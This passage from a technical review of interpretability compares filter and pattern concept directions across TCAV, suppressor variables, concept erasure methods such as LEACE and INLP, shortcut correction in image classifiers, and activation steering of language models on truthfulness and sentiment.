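The methods may tie in ResNet18 because, as Pahde and colleagues point out, its sensitivity is spread over all 49 positions of the layer, so noise in irrelevant regions matters less. There may also be a simpler reason. The standard ResNet18 averages the output of its last block over positions and then applies one linear layer. If the activations came from the end of that block, which would account for the uniform maps, the readout is linear and every example has the same sensitivity for a given class. Any fixed direction, even a random one, would then score 0 or 1, exactly 0.5 from the midpoint. In that case, the tie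 would show only that the test could not tell the methods apart in this network, and would not be evidence that filters work well there.

The measure also ignores the sign of the sensitivity. If the class-defining wing always counts against the class, the direction has a TCAV score of 0, but its result on this measure is as perfect as that of a direction that is right for every image. The sensitivity maps for patterns show positive sensitivity where it should be, but only for a few sample images.

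The experiment also tests only concepts that the network must use, so a method that found strong reliance on every concept would get a perfect score. FunnyBirds could also be used to test concepts that the network does not need, because eyes, feet and tails vary at random and never define a class. The toy model includes a concept that the readout ignores, and patterns pass that test, but the model's distractor is independent of the concept by design.

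So the results for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 are the best evidence here that patterns improve TCAV. The objection to the "true" direction doesn't apply to them, nor does it apply to some of the researchers' measurements of networks they corrected to ignore a concept. But the VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 results don't show how often either kind of direction produces a false alarm in a real network.

### Should an explanation include suppressor variables?

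A suppressor variable has a zero entry in the pattern but may have a large weight in the filter. Researchers disagree about whether a good explanation of the detector should include such a variable.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, argue that a feature should be called important only if it is statistically associated with the label, and that influencing the model's output is not enough. They therefore count it as a false positive when an explanation highlights a suppressor, which has no such association.

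Their main reason is that people can misinterpret explanations. Their example resembles the blood-pressure case from the first section, except that the model corrects a physiological marker for the patient's sex instead of age. A clinician who sees the model's weight on sex may conclude that sex is a risk factor. Another clinician, who knows that it isn't, may wrongly decide that the model is untrustworthy.

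*Explainable AI needs formalization*, by Haufe and colleagues, gives a more fundamental argument. Suppose one feature, $x_2$, is independent of the label $y$, and another is $x_1=y-x_2$. The detector $x_1+x_2$ weights both features equally and recovers $y$ exactly. If something in the world raises $x_2$ by one unit, $x_1$ falls by one unit and the output stays the same. So despite the weight on $x_2$, the output doesn't depend on $x_2$ for any input the data can produce. Explanation methods that change one feature while holding the others fixed don't show this, because they create inputs that never occur.

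To see how common the problem is, Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 8-by-8-pixel images. The signal occupied the upper and lower left corners, and a distractor occupied the upper left and upper right. They trained linear classifiers and measured how well explanation methods ranked pixels with signal above pixels without it. At the highest signal strength, patterns had a near-perfect AUROC. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single input, levelled off at about 0.6, as did methods that shuffle one feature at a time. Some methods gave more importance to the corner with only the distractor than to the corner with only the signal.

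The benchmark shows that many popular methods highlight suppressors, but it can't be used to decide whether they should. It defines a pixel as important if its entry in the pattern that generated the data is nonzero, so patterns have the same built-in advantage as in the alignment test.

The argument for including suppressors is that the detector is less accurate without them. In the two-channel example, setting the weight on channel 2 to zero lowers the detector's accuracy from 99.0% to 93.1%. Shuffling channel 2 among the examples lowers it to 88.1%, because the detector then adds unrelated noise to the score instead of cancelling noise. The variance of the score within a class rises from 0.42 to 1.02 when the weight is zero and to 1.62 when the channel is shuffled, so shuffling increases it by twice as much. Wilming and colleagues derive the same two-to-one ratio for squared error in their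 general two-feature model. They take such results as a reason to distrust explanation methods based on removing features. But an engineer who deleted channel 2 because its pattern entry was zero would still make the detector less accurate.

Suppressors also create a vulnerability that a pattern doesn't reveal. In the two-channel example, an average input without the concept scores −1.5, and the threshold is 0. Someone who can alter only channel 2 can bring that input to the threshold by raising the channel by just 0.75, slightly less than two of its standard deviations. So an auditor looking for ways to fool the detector needs its weights.

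In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) consider features that help a decoder without being associated with the label. They object to other researchers calling these features confounds, and propose the term "brain state context". In their framework, such a feature must either influence one of the other features or share a cause with them, so it reveals something about how the system works that a pattern would leave out. They regard this as an advantage of decoding models and blame the pitfalls on careless interpretation.

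The two sides largely answer different questions. A pattern shows where and how strongly the concept appears in the activations. A filter's weights show how the detector's score responds if one coordinate changes and the others don't. A clinician looking for signs of a disease needs the pattern, and a developer deciding which inputs to drop needs the filter's weights. Haufe and colleagues accept that developers may want to know every feature a model uses, and argue that no single explanation can serve every purpose.

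Comparing the filter weights with the pattern shows which weights serve only to cancel noise. A coordinate with a large weight and a zero pattern entry is cancelling something, and the covariance can help identify what.

TCAV combines the network's gradient, which is a filter, with a concept direction, which should be a pattern. The gradient describes how the network computes its output, so it should include any suppressors the readout uses, and converting it into a pattern would be a mistake. The concept direction describes how the concept changes activations, so it should exclude suppressors. For example, if the readout has weights (1, 2) and the concept changes activations by (3, 0), multiplying them coordinate by coordinate gives (3, 0). The concept therefore affects the output only through channel 1, even though the readout also uses channel 2.

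### Concepts that a difference of means cannot show

Requiring an association between each feature and the label can exclude too much. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use a toy problem that illustrates this. Two independent signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ determine the label, which is positive when they have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. The features are

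$$x_1=s_1+d,\qquad x_2=s_2-d,\qquad x_3=d,$$

where $d$ is a distractor. The third feature is a suppressor, and a detector needs it to remove $d$ from the other two. But $x_1$ and $x_2$ are also independent of the label when taken one at a time, because knowing one signal doesn't help to predict whether the other has the same sign. The difference of means is zero in all three coordinates. A strict test of association would reject every feature, including the two that carry the signals.

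Gjølbye and colleagues solve this with PatternLocal, a method that computes patterns locally. It approximates the model near one input with a linear function, then regresses the features of nearby training examples on that function's output. In the toy problem, the gradient generally has a nonzero entry for the suppressor. The corresponding pattern entry is exactly zero if the covariance comes from the whole dataset, and almost zero in their simulation with nearby examples. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ keep their importance.

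They regress on the model's output instead of the true label because, they point out, using the true label would explain the task and not the model. The same choice arises for any pattern. A pattern computed from concept labels shows where the concept appears, and one computed from a model's output shows which features vary with the model's decisions. An auditor can confuse the two when the model is accurate, because its output then nearly matches the label.

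### From association to cause

A feature that varies with a model's decisions does not necessarily influence them. Weichwald and colleagues work out which causal conclusions patterns and filters allow. They call a feature relevant for encoding if it is associated with the label, as a nonzero pattern entry indicates. A feature is relevant for decoding if it adds information about the label once all the other features are known. What follows depends on whether the label describes a stimulus that the experimenter assigned at random or a response that comes after the activity:

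| Relevant for encoding | Relevant for decoding | Label is a randomised stimulus | Label is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The feature is an effect of the stimulus | The feature may be a cause of the response |
| Yes | No | It is an indirect effect | It is not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | It is not an effect but provides context | It is not a cause but provides context |
| No | No | It is neither an effect nor context | It is neither a cause nor context |

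A pattern supports a firm causal claim only when the experimenter controls the stimulus. A nonzero entry then shows that the stimulus affects the feature. If the pattern is for a response instead, a nonzero entry may arise because the feature and the response share a cause. "Indirect" in the table means that the effect passes through other measured features.

Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to brain recordings from 18 people they had told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. The results suggested that the instruction directly affected rhythms over sensorimotor or visual areas, but affected some higher areas only through other cortical activity. A pattern alone could not have separated direct from indirect effects, because activity in both kinds of area varies with the instruction.

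The rules assume that every dependence shows up in the data. In practice, researchers count a feature as irrelevant when a test detects no dependence, but they may have had too few examples to detect one. The rules also assume that separate influences don't mask one another. This assumption fails in the toy problem from Gjølbye and colleagues, where the signals in $x_1$ and $x_2$ determine the label although neither feature alone is associated with it.

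A pattern can relate a neural network's activations to either a stimulus or the network's output. If an experimenter adds timestamps to randomly chosen images, the pattern shows how timestamps affect the activations. The output, however, is a response to the activations. If two neurons both detect wings but only one feeds into the readout, both vary with the output, so a pattern computed from the output cannot show which one matters. An analyst can compute the gradient of a network's output with respect to each neuron, which is not possible for a brain. TCAV uses these gradients, so it can show more than the association that a pattern captures.

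In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) caution that successful decoding by a detector shows that a brain region contains certain information, but not how the brain computes or uses it. For example, a linear decoder could distinguish a picture of a cat from a picture of a dog using activity in the retina, which doesn't recognise animals. They also warn that an encoding model's weights can be hard to interpret when several of its predictors are correlated. This applies to controlled patterns from joint regression, where each coefficient describes the concept's effect with the other labelled concepts held fixed, so adding or dropping a label can change it.

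TCAV itself reaches a causal conclusion only if the concept direction is free of confounds. For a linear readout $f(x)=g\cdot x+b$, the sensitivity with a pattern is

$$g\cdot\Delta=\text{mean output with the concept}-\text{mean output without it}.$$

An auditor could get this number without any concept direction by comparing the network's average outputs for the two groups, so it is no more causal than that comparison. Suppose a résumé model uses only years of experience, and the men in the contrast set have more experience on average than the women. The pattern for gender then includes experience, and TCAV wrongly indicates that the model uses gender. A controlled pattern that holds experience fixed would give a sensitivity of zero.

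Even with a clean direction, the sensitivity measures only the effect of a very small change in the activations, while a real concept may change them a lot. For example, suppose a readout computes $\max(0,\,x-2)$ from a single activation $x$, and a concept moves $x$ from 0 to 3. The gradient at 0 is zero, so the sensitivity is zero, but the concept raises the output from 0 to 1. Adding the whole pattern to the activation and recomputing the output would detect this effect.

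The chosen activations may also miss part of the concept's influence. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that a brain region need not lie on every path from input to output, and neither does a language model's activation at a single word. Low sensitivity at that word doesn't rule out an effect through other words. If the auditor can edit the concept in the inputs, for instance by swapping a bird's wing or the name on a résumé, they can compare the outputs before and after the edit. This comparison measures the effect through every path and doesn't require a concept direction.

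## Removing a concept or a model's dependence on it

If a company finds that its résumé model uses applicants' gender, it can erase gender from the activations so that later layers can't use it. It can instead retrain the readout to ignore gender, which leaves the information in the activations for other uses, such as choosing the right pronoun in a summary. Both corrections need the pattern, and erasure can also use the filter to calculate how much to subtract from each activation.

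### Making a readout ignore the concept

For an affine readout, $f(x)=g\cdot x+b$, the sensitivity to an unconfounded pattern $a$ is $g\cdot a$, so the concept has no effect only if

$$g\cdot a=0 .$$

The readout's weights must be orthogonal to the pattern. Fel and colleagues point out that making them orthogonal to the filter instead does not determine the value of $g\cdot a$.

Removing the filter's component from a model's readout weights can increase the model's dependence on the concept. In the two-channel example, with pattern (3, 0) and filter (1, 2), the output of a readout with weights (1, −1) rises by 3 when the concept appears. Removing the filter's component changes the weights to (1.2, −0.6), and the output then rises by 3.6. Removing the pattern's component instead gives (0, −1), and the concept no longer affects the output.

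### Erasing the concept from the activations

The simplest erasure reads one number from each activation and subtracts that multiple of a fixed vector:

$$x'=x-(r\cdot x)\,d,\qquad r\cdot d=1 .$$

Here $x$ is measured from its average, $r$ determines how much to subtract, and $d$ is the direction of the subtraction. The same edit applies to the class means, so the difference between them becomes

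$$\Delta'=\Delta-(r\cdot\Delta)\,d .$$

This is zero only if $d$ points along $\Delta$, the pattern. The choice of $r$ is free as long as $r\cdot\Delta$ is not zero.

Linear erasure requires equal class means. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear detector can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is convex. Equal means are sufficient because, for a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at that class's average score. If the class means are equal, a linear detector has the same average score in every class, so always giving that score does at least as well.

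Projecting out the filter means using the filter as both $r$ and $d$. If the angle between the filter and the pattern is $\theta$, the class means end up $\sin\theta$ times as far apart as before. Sadeghi and Becker measured cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 in language models, at which 89% to 97% of the distance would remain.

In the two-channel example, a new detector fitted after the projection is still right 90.1% of the time:

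| Erasure | Remaining difference of means | Best linear accuracy afterwards | Mean squared change to activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0) | 99.0% | 0 |
| Project out the filter | (2.4, −1.2) | 90.1% | 0.53 |
| Project out the pattern | (0, 0) | 50% | 3.27 |
| Read with the filter, subtract along the pattern | (0, 0) | 50% | 2.67 |

Projecting out the filter also affects readouts that never used the concept. Before the projection, a readout of channel 2 alone has the same average whether or not the concept is present. The projection changes channel 2 to $0.2x_2-0.4x_1$, so its average is 1.2 lower when the concept is present. An analyst who used this projection to test whether a network relies on the concept would be testing a network with a new dependence created by the projection. Subtracting along the pattern cannot create this dependence, because it does not change the output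 of any linear readout orthogonal to the pattern.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a popular method, fits a linear classifier, projects out its weights (a filter), and repeats on what remains. Belrose and colleagues ran it for 20 rounds to remove part-of-speech information from the language model BERT. This removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still identify parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. Their own method equalised the class means by removing 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of categories.

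### LEACE: reading with the filter and subtracting along the pattern

That method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), looks for the smallest edit that makes the class means equal. For a two-valued concept, the filter emerges from a short argument. Subtract along $\Delta$, as erasure requires, and scale $r$ so that $r\cdot\Delta=1$. The mean squared change to the activations is then

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\operatorname{Var}(r\cdot x).$$

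The smallest edit therefore uses the score with the least variance for a fixed gap between the classes, which is the filter's score. With $w=\Sigma_x^{-1}\Delta$ and $\mu$ the overall mean, the full formula is

$$x'=x-\frac{w\cdot(x-\mu)}{w\cdot\Delta}\,\Delta .$$

Measuring the size of the edit differently changes only the constant $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, so the best $r$ stays the same. Belrose and colleagues prove the stronger result that no affine edit achieves the same erasure with a smaller change under any norm defined by an inner product.

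In the two-channel example, projecting out the pattern sets channel 1 to zero. LEACE replaces channel 1 with $-2x_2$, the best linear estimate of the noise in that channel. This keeps the part of channel 1 that is unrelated to the concept and predictable from channel 2. The difference matters when later layers stay fixed, because they were trained on activations with the usual correlations. A linear readout retrained after the erasure could perform equally well on either version, since each is a linear function of the other.

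Belrose and colleagues measured how much erasure harms prediction when a model's layers are fixed, by removing part-of-speech information from every layer of seven language models. They edited the layers in order, fitting each erasure to activations that the earlier edits had already changed. They compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which also equalises the class means but doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte of text to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. A predictor that uses only how common each token is has a loss of 2.90.

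SAL caused more damage than LEACE in all seven models, so an analyst who used SAL alone would overestimate how much the models depend on parts of speech. LEACE may also do more than remove the target concept. In the two largest Pythia models, it raised the loss to 3.57 and 3.20 bits, above the 2.66 bits obtained from token frequencies alone.

The choice of erasure method can change where a network appears to use a concept. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. INLP removed so many dimensions that its effect is hard to attribute to the loss of part-of-speech information.

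A sparse autoencoder's encoder computes how active each learned feature is in an activation, and its decoder rebuilds the activation by summing one vector per feature, scaled by that feature's activity. Fel and colleagues therefore treat the encoder's rows as filters and the decoder's columns as patterns. The two coincide only if the feature vectors are orthogonal. When features often occur together, a feature's encoder row can point away from the other features' vectors while its decoder column does not. Fel and colleagues recommend the encoder row for detecting a feature and the decoder column for specifying what a model should ignore. Removing a feature by subtracting its activity times its decoder column has the same form as LEACE, although training does not guarantee that the column is the difference of means for any human concept.

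### What linear erasure leaves behind

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank examples by the concept even when examples with and without it have equal means, because AUROC is not a convex loss. Suppose a score is 1 for 90% of examples with the concept, −9 for the other 10%, and 0 for all examples without it. Both averages are 0, but the AUROC is 0.9.

A nonlinear detector can find a concept even when the mean activations are the same with and without it. For example, if a coordinate is always 0 without the concept and equally often 3 and −3 with it, both means are 0, but the coordinate's square identifies the concept perfectly. The later layers of a network are nonlinear and could compute this square. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear detector without damaging the activations, unless the editor knows in detail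 how the data were generated.

A third kind of leak appears when the concept is correlated with the task. Suppose activations have two coordinates: $p$ is 1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses, and $k$ is 1 for women and −1 for men. If 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are surgeons, the difference of means for gender is (−1.2, 2), which includes profession as a confound. Subtracting along it leaves only one independent quantity, $p+0.6k$:

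| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Nurses | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| Average over everyone of that gender | 0 | 0 |

The erasure makes the overall averages for women and men equal, as intended. But women now score 1.2 higher than men in the same profession, whereas $p$ alone was the same for both. With some noise added, a profession classifier would miss a larger share of male surgeons than of female surgeons.

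A controlled pattern, which holds profession fixed, is (0, 1) here, so subtracting along it would leave $p$ unchanged. Men and women in the same profession would then look identical, although a detector could still predict gender from profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes equality over the whole population from equality within each task category. A fair profession classifier usually needs the second, so the plain difference of means can be the wrong direction to erase.

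The same issue may affect LEACE's results on real biographies. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations and measured the gender gap in how often a classifier recognised a person's true profession. Without refitting the classifier, the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. After refitting, accuracy was 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Making the overall means for men and women equal does not control this gap, because it compares men and women within each profession.

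### Correcting image classifiers that rely on a shortcut

Retraining the readout avoids editing the activations directly. Pahde and colleagues tested filters and patterns for this purpose with RR-ClArC, a method that fine-tunes a classifier with an extra penalty:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\beta\,\big(\nabla f(x)\cdot h\big)^2 .$$

The penalty is zero only when the readout's gradient is orthogonal to the concept direction $h$. For an affine readout with $h=a$, this means $g\cdot a=0$.

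The researchers first encouraged networks to learn a shortcut, using the timestamped melanoma pictures and brightened hand X-rays described earlier. They then fine-tuned each network for ten epochs, taking $h$ from either a pattern or one of four kinds of linear classifier, and chose $\beta$ using validation data. They tested the networks on a clean set with no artefacts and a biased set with the artefact in every image. Accuracy on the biased set is a fair way to compare the directions because it doesn't depend on any definition of the true concept direction.

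| Network and task | Biased: uncorrected | Biased: best filter | Biased: pattern | Clean: uncorrected | Clean: pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, bone age | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| VGG16, skin lesions | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| ResNet18, bone age | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| ResNet18, skin lesions | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| EfficientNet-B0, bone age | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
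| EfficientNet-B0, skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

On the biased sets, the pattern beat every filter in five of the six cases, with the widest margin for VGG16 on skin lesions. For VGG16 on bone age, the best filter also lowered clean accuracy from 0.78 to 0.69, while the pattern did not reduce it. The standard errors are about 0.01.

The exception is ResNet18 on bone age, where the pattern tied with the worst filter at 0.67 and logistic regression reached 0.74. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals may be correlated with the artefact's direction. This is plausible because they brightened X-rays from only one age group. If they compared those X-rays with images from all ages, the pattern would include features of that age group, and the penalty would discourage the network from using them.

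Correcting with the pattern also reduced accuracy on clean images in some cases, by 0.05 for EfficientNet on bone age and by 0.08 for ResNet18 on skin lesions. Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how common the artefact is. From the figures above, the corrected ResNet18 makes fewer errors than the original only if timestamps appear on more than about 30% of the images.

The results for EfficientNet on bone age are weak evidence against filters. Three of the four filters used the largest $\beta$ the researchers tried, so a stronger penalty might have helped. In later runs by the same group, filters reached 0.70 to 0.75 on this biased set, and the pattern reached 0.75. On skin lesions, the pattern still did better, reaching 0.72 while the filters reached at most 0.67.

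The choice between filter and pattern mattered less for artefacts that occur naturally in the skin pictures. With VGG16, the pattern raised accuracy on pictures with an added plaster from 0.75 to 0.79, while filters raised it to between 0.76 and 0.78. On pictures with a ruler, the pattern raised accuracy from 0.72 to 0.79, and filters raised it to between 0.74 and 0.77. For skin-marker lines, the choice made no measurable difference. With EfficientNet, correcting for plasters with the pattern lowered accuracy even on pictures that contained them, from 0.82 to 0.79.

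### From the best predictor to the most variance

Those experiments compare separate methods. Fel and colleagues instead vary the direction gradually, using continuum regression, a technique that Stone and Brooks introduced in 1990. For a direction $v$ of length 1, let $V(v)$ be the variance of the score $v\cdot x$ over the whole dataset, and let $R^2(v)$ be the squared correlation between that score and the label. The technique chooses the $v$ that maximises

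$$R^2(v)\,V(v)^\gamma .$$

At $\gamma=0$, only prediction counts and the result is the filter, but as $\gamma$ grows without limit, variance dominates and the result approaches the first principal component of the activations.

At $\gamma=1$, the result is exactly the difference of means. To prove this, code the label as ±½ with both values equally common. The label has variance ¼, and its covariance with the score is $v\cdot\Delta/4$. The squared correlation is therefore

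$$R^2(v)=\frac{(v\cdot\Delta)^2/16}{V(v)/4}=\frac{(v\cdot\Delta)^2}{4\,V(v)},$$

and multiplying by the variance gives

$$R^2(v)\,V(v)=\frac{(v\cdot\Delta)^2}{4}\le\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{4}.$$

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, with equality only when $v$ lies along $\Delta$. So the difference of means maximises predictivity times variance.

In the two-channel example, the direction starts 63° from the pattern at $\gamma=0$, meets it at $\gamma=1$, and ends about 5° past it. For $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the directions are the same as in the shrinkage family described earlier, with $\lambda=\gamma V(v)/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma$ above 1, the direction moves past the pattern, which never happens with shrinkage.

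Fel and colleagues tested these directions on their own version of Waterbirds, a benchmark for telling landbirds from waterbirds. In their 2,066 training images, every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. The test set showed both types of bird on both backgrounds. The researchers trained linear and nonlinear readouts on the activations of DINOv2, a pretrained image network that they kept fixed. During training, they penalised reliance on the background along directions estimated from the validation set at different values of $\gamma$. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

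| γ | Direction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Filter | About 61% with the linear readout and 63% with the nonlinear one |
| 1 | Difference of means | Start of a plateau |
| 1 to 2 | Past the difference of means | Plateau; the nonlinear readout gains about 1.5 points near 1.5 |
| Above 2 | Closer to the principal component | Accuracy declines |

The difference between the filter and the plateau is large. In a related test that took the difference of means from paired images, the same kinds of readout reached more than 94%. Fel and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the filter points along coordinates that vary little, so even with the penalty, the readout can use the background through coordinates that vary a lot. Too large a $\gamma$ causes the opposite problem, because it penalises variation unrelated to the background.

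Estimation error may explain part of the filter's poor result, since the validation set had 512 images and the activations had 384 dimensions. By the rule given earlier for independent examples, an unpenalised filter fitted to that many examples would keep only about half of its separation. An ordinary logistic-regression direction did better than the $\gamma=0$ filter but worse than the plateau.

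The extra 1.5 points near $\gamma=1.5$ are much less certain. Each of the four test groups contained 128 images, so the gain is about two images in a group, and the linear readout showed no gain. This gives little reason to tune $\gamma$ when the difference of means needs no tuning.

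## Steering a language model: does the best detector also change behaviour best?

Steering changes what a model does by adding a direction to its activations while it runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,h .$$

Here $h$ is a concept direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. The addition happens at one chosen layer, usually at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model then generates.

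People often reuse a detector's weights as $h$ because they already have them. But according to Sadeghi and Becker's summary of earlier work, Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the difference of means can steer better than a trained detector's weights. Comparing two fixed directions doesn't show whether a direction between them would steer better still, or whether the better one simply pushed the model harder.

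### Matching side effects before comparing directions

A stronger push usually changes the target behaviour more, but it also disturbs the model's other behaviour. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) takes the common precaution of giving all the vectors the same length, but this isn't enough for a fair comparison, because a network reacts more strongly to some directions than to others.

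The two-channel example from the first section illustrates the problem. Suppose the behaviour depends on the sum of the two channels, and a push of $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ disturbs the model's predictions on unrelated text by $K=\delta_1^2+4\delta_2^2$. Since $K$ grows with the square of the push, $\sqrt K$ is the fair unit for comparing strengths.

| Direction | Effect at length 1 | √K at length 1 | Effect when √K = 1 |
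|---|---|---|---|
| Filter (1, 2) | 1.34 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Pattern (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| In between (1, 0.25) | 1.21 | 1.08 | 1.12 |

The filter steers 27% worse than the pattern when the two are compared at equal side effect, though it seems to steer 34% better at equal length. A direction between the two steers better than either at equal side effect.

In general, let $g$ be the gradient of the behaviour, and let the side effect of a small push $\delta$ be $K\approx\delta^\top F\delta$, where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the unrelated predictions are. The best direction at a fixed side effect is then $F^{-1}g$. This has the same form as the filter, $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, but $F$ and $g$ come from the network's later layers rather than from the labelled examples. So neither a filter nor a pattern is guaranteed to steer best. The argument for the pattern is that it approximates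 the change the later layers normally receive when the concept appears, but whether that approximation is good enough has to be measured.

### Detection and steering along one family of directions

Sadeghi and Becker measured this with the $w_\lambda$ family described earlier, which runs from a covariance-adjusted detector at small $\lambda$ to the difference of means at large $\lambda$. They tested the difference of means itself and 13 values of $\lambda$ from $0.001\tau$ to $1000\tau$, where $\tau$ is the average variance. They steered LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, each at a layer a little under halfway through the network.

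For truthfulness, they estimated the directions from labelled answers to half of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They then steered the models on the other 409 questions and measured the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, they estimated the directions from 1,000 Yelp reviews. Each steering prompt was the first 24 words of another review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and they measured the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

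They measured the side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between next-word predictions with and without steering on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. For each model and concept, they compared all directions at the same divergence, interpolating between six steering strengths. They set that divergence to the value that the difference of means produced when the added vector was 10% as long as the activation, or 1% for Gemma, whose activations are far larger.

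The table gives the range of $\lambda$ within one standard error of the best result for each use. The last column is the effect of the direction at $\lambda=\tau$, as a share of the effect of the difference of means:

| Concept and model | Best for detection | Best for steering | Steering effect at λ = τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 21% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 25% |
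| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 64% |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 3τ | 32τ | 76% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 79% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 100% |

In all six cases, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was. For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best detector, which was at 3τ in two of the models, steered about as strongly as the difference of means (0.99 to 1.11 times), and only directions between the two steered better.

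The order of the two optima is robust. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten depths with a coarser set of six directions, and the order held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early LLaMA layer where the difference of means didn't steer truthfulness at all. The best steering direction stayed at 3τ or beyond when they read the results at budgets from a quarter to four times the original. The order also held in the four cases where they could reach the budget by rotating activations toward the direction instead of adding it.

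The depth test also shows that a concept can stay easy to detect at layers where steering barely changes the answer. At layer 10 of LLaMA, the best detector of truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.946, and steering with the difference of means moved the answer margin by 0.455 nats. At layer 28, the AUROC was still 0.937, but the steering effect had fallen to 0.011 nats, even though the budget was larger.

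These effects are modest changes in likelihood. At the main layer, the difference of means raised the odds of the true answer against its closest rival by a factor of about 1.4 in LLaMA and 1.8 in Qwen. Steering at that strength will leave many answers unchanged.

### Predicting the steering effect from an angle

Sadeghi and Becker offer a simple explanation for these curves. Suppose the behaviour responds only to the part of the push that lies along $\Delta$. The effect of a direction is then proportional to its strength times its cosine with $\Delta$. At a fixed side effect,

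$$\frac{S(\lambda)}{S(\Delta)}\approx\frac{\alpha_\lambda}{\alpha_\Delta}\cos(w_\lambda,\Delta),$$

where $S$ is the steering effect and $\alpha$ is the strength at which each direction uses up the budget. Directions at the detector end have cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with $\Delta$, and the budget lets them push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. The extra strength doesn't make up for the poor angle.

The formula needs the measured side effects, but apart from $S(\Delta)$ it needs no steering results. Each cell below gives the predicted ratio and then the measured one:

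| Concept and model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.38 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.33 / 0.25 | 0.79 / 0.80 | 1.11 / 1.12 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.33 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 1.07 | 0.58 / 1.03 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.59 / 0.76 | 0.93 / 1.21 | 1.12 / 1.29 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.63 / 0.79 | 1.03 / 1.42 | 1.19 / 1.51 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.57 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 1.27 | 0.86 / 1.16 |

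The prediction correctly locates the best steering directions in all six cases, and its correlation with the measured curve is at least 0.91. For truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen, most of the predicted values are also close to the measured ones.

Some predictions are above 1, the maximum for a cosine. The 1.19 for sentiment in Qwen therefore means the direction at 100τ could be applied at least 19% more strongly than the difference of means before using up the budget. So part of the advantage of in-between directions is that they disturb the model less at a given strength.

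However, the measured value there is 1.51, so a push at right angles to $\Delta$ must also change sentiment, contrary to the formula's assumption.

The formula fails for Gemma for a different reason. Gemma's difference of means, $\Delta$, has a large component that neither detects the concept nor steers the model, and this lowers the cosine of every useful direction with $\Delta$. Suppose this component made up half of the squared length of $\Delta$. The direction of the useful half would have a cosine of 0.71 with $\Delta$, so the formula would predict 71% of the effect of steering along $\Delta$ at equal strength. The actual effect would be 141%, because none of the push would be wasted on the useless component.

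The difference of means is a poor detector in Gemma, but steering with it moved the truthfulness margin by 0.56 nats, nearly as much as in Qwen. A direction can therefore steer a model even if it detects the concept poorly.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a related gap for function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as naming a word's category. These vectors steered models at layers where applying the model's output weights directly to the activations revealed nothing about the answer. This is a weaker detection method than a trained filter, so the gap may be narrower than the title suggests.

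### Where an in-between direction beats the pattern

The pattern direction, which is the difference of means, was not the best vector for steering sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best $\lambda$ on one half of the held-out data and tested it on the other half, where the resulting direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means. For truthfulness, no gain reached the 10% they had required in advance.

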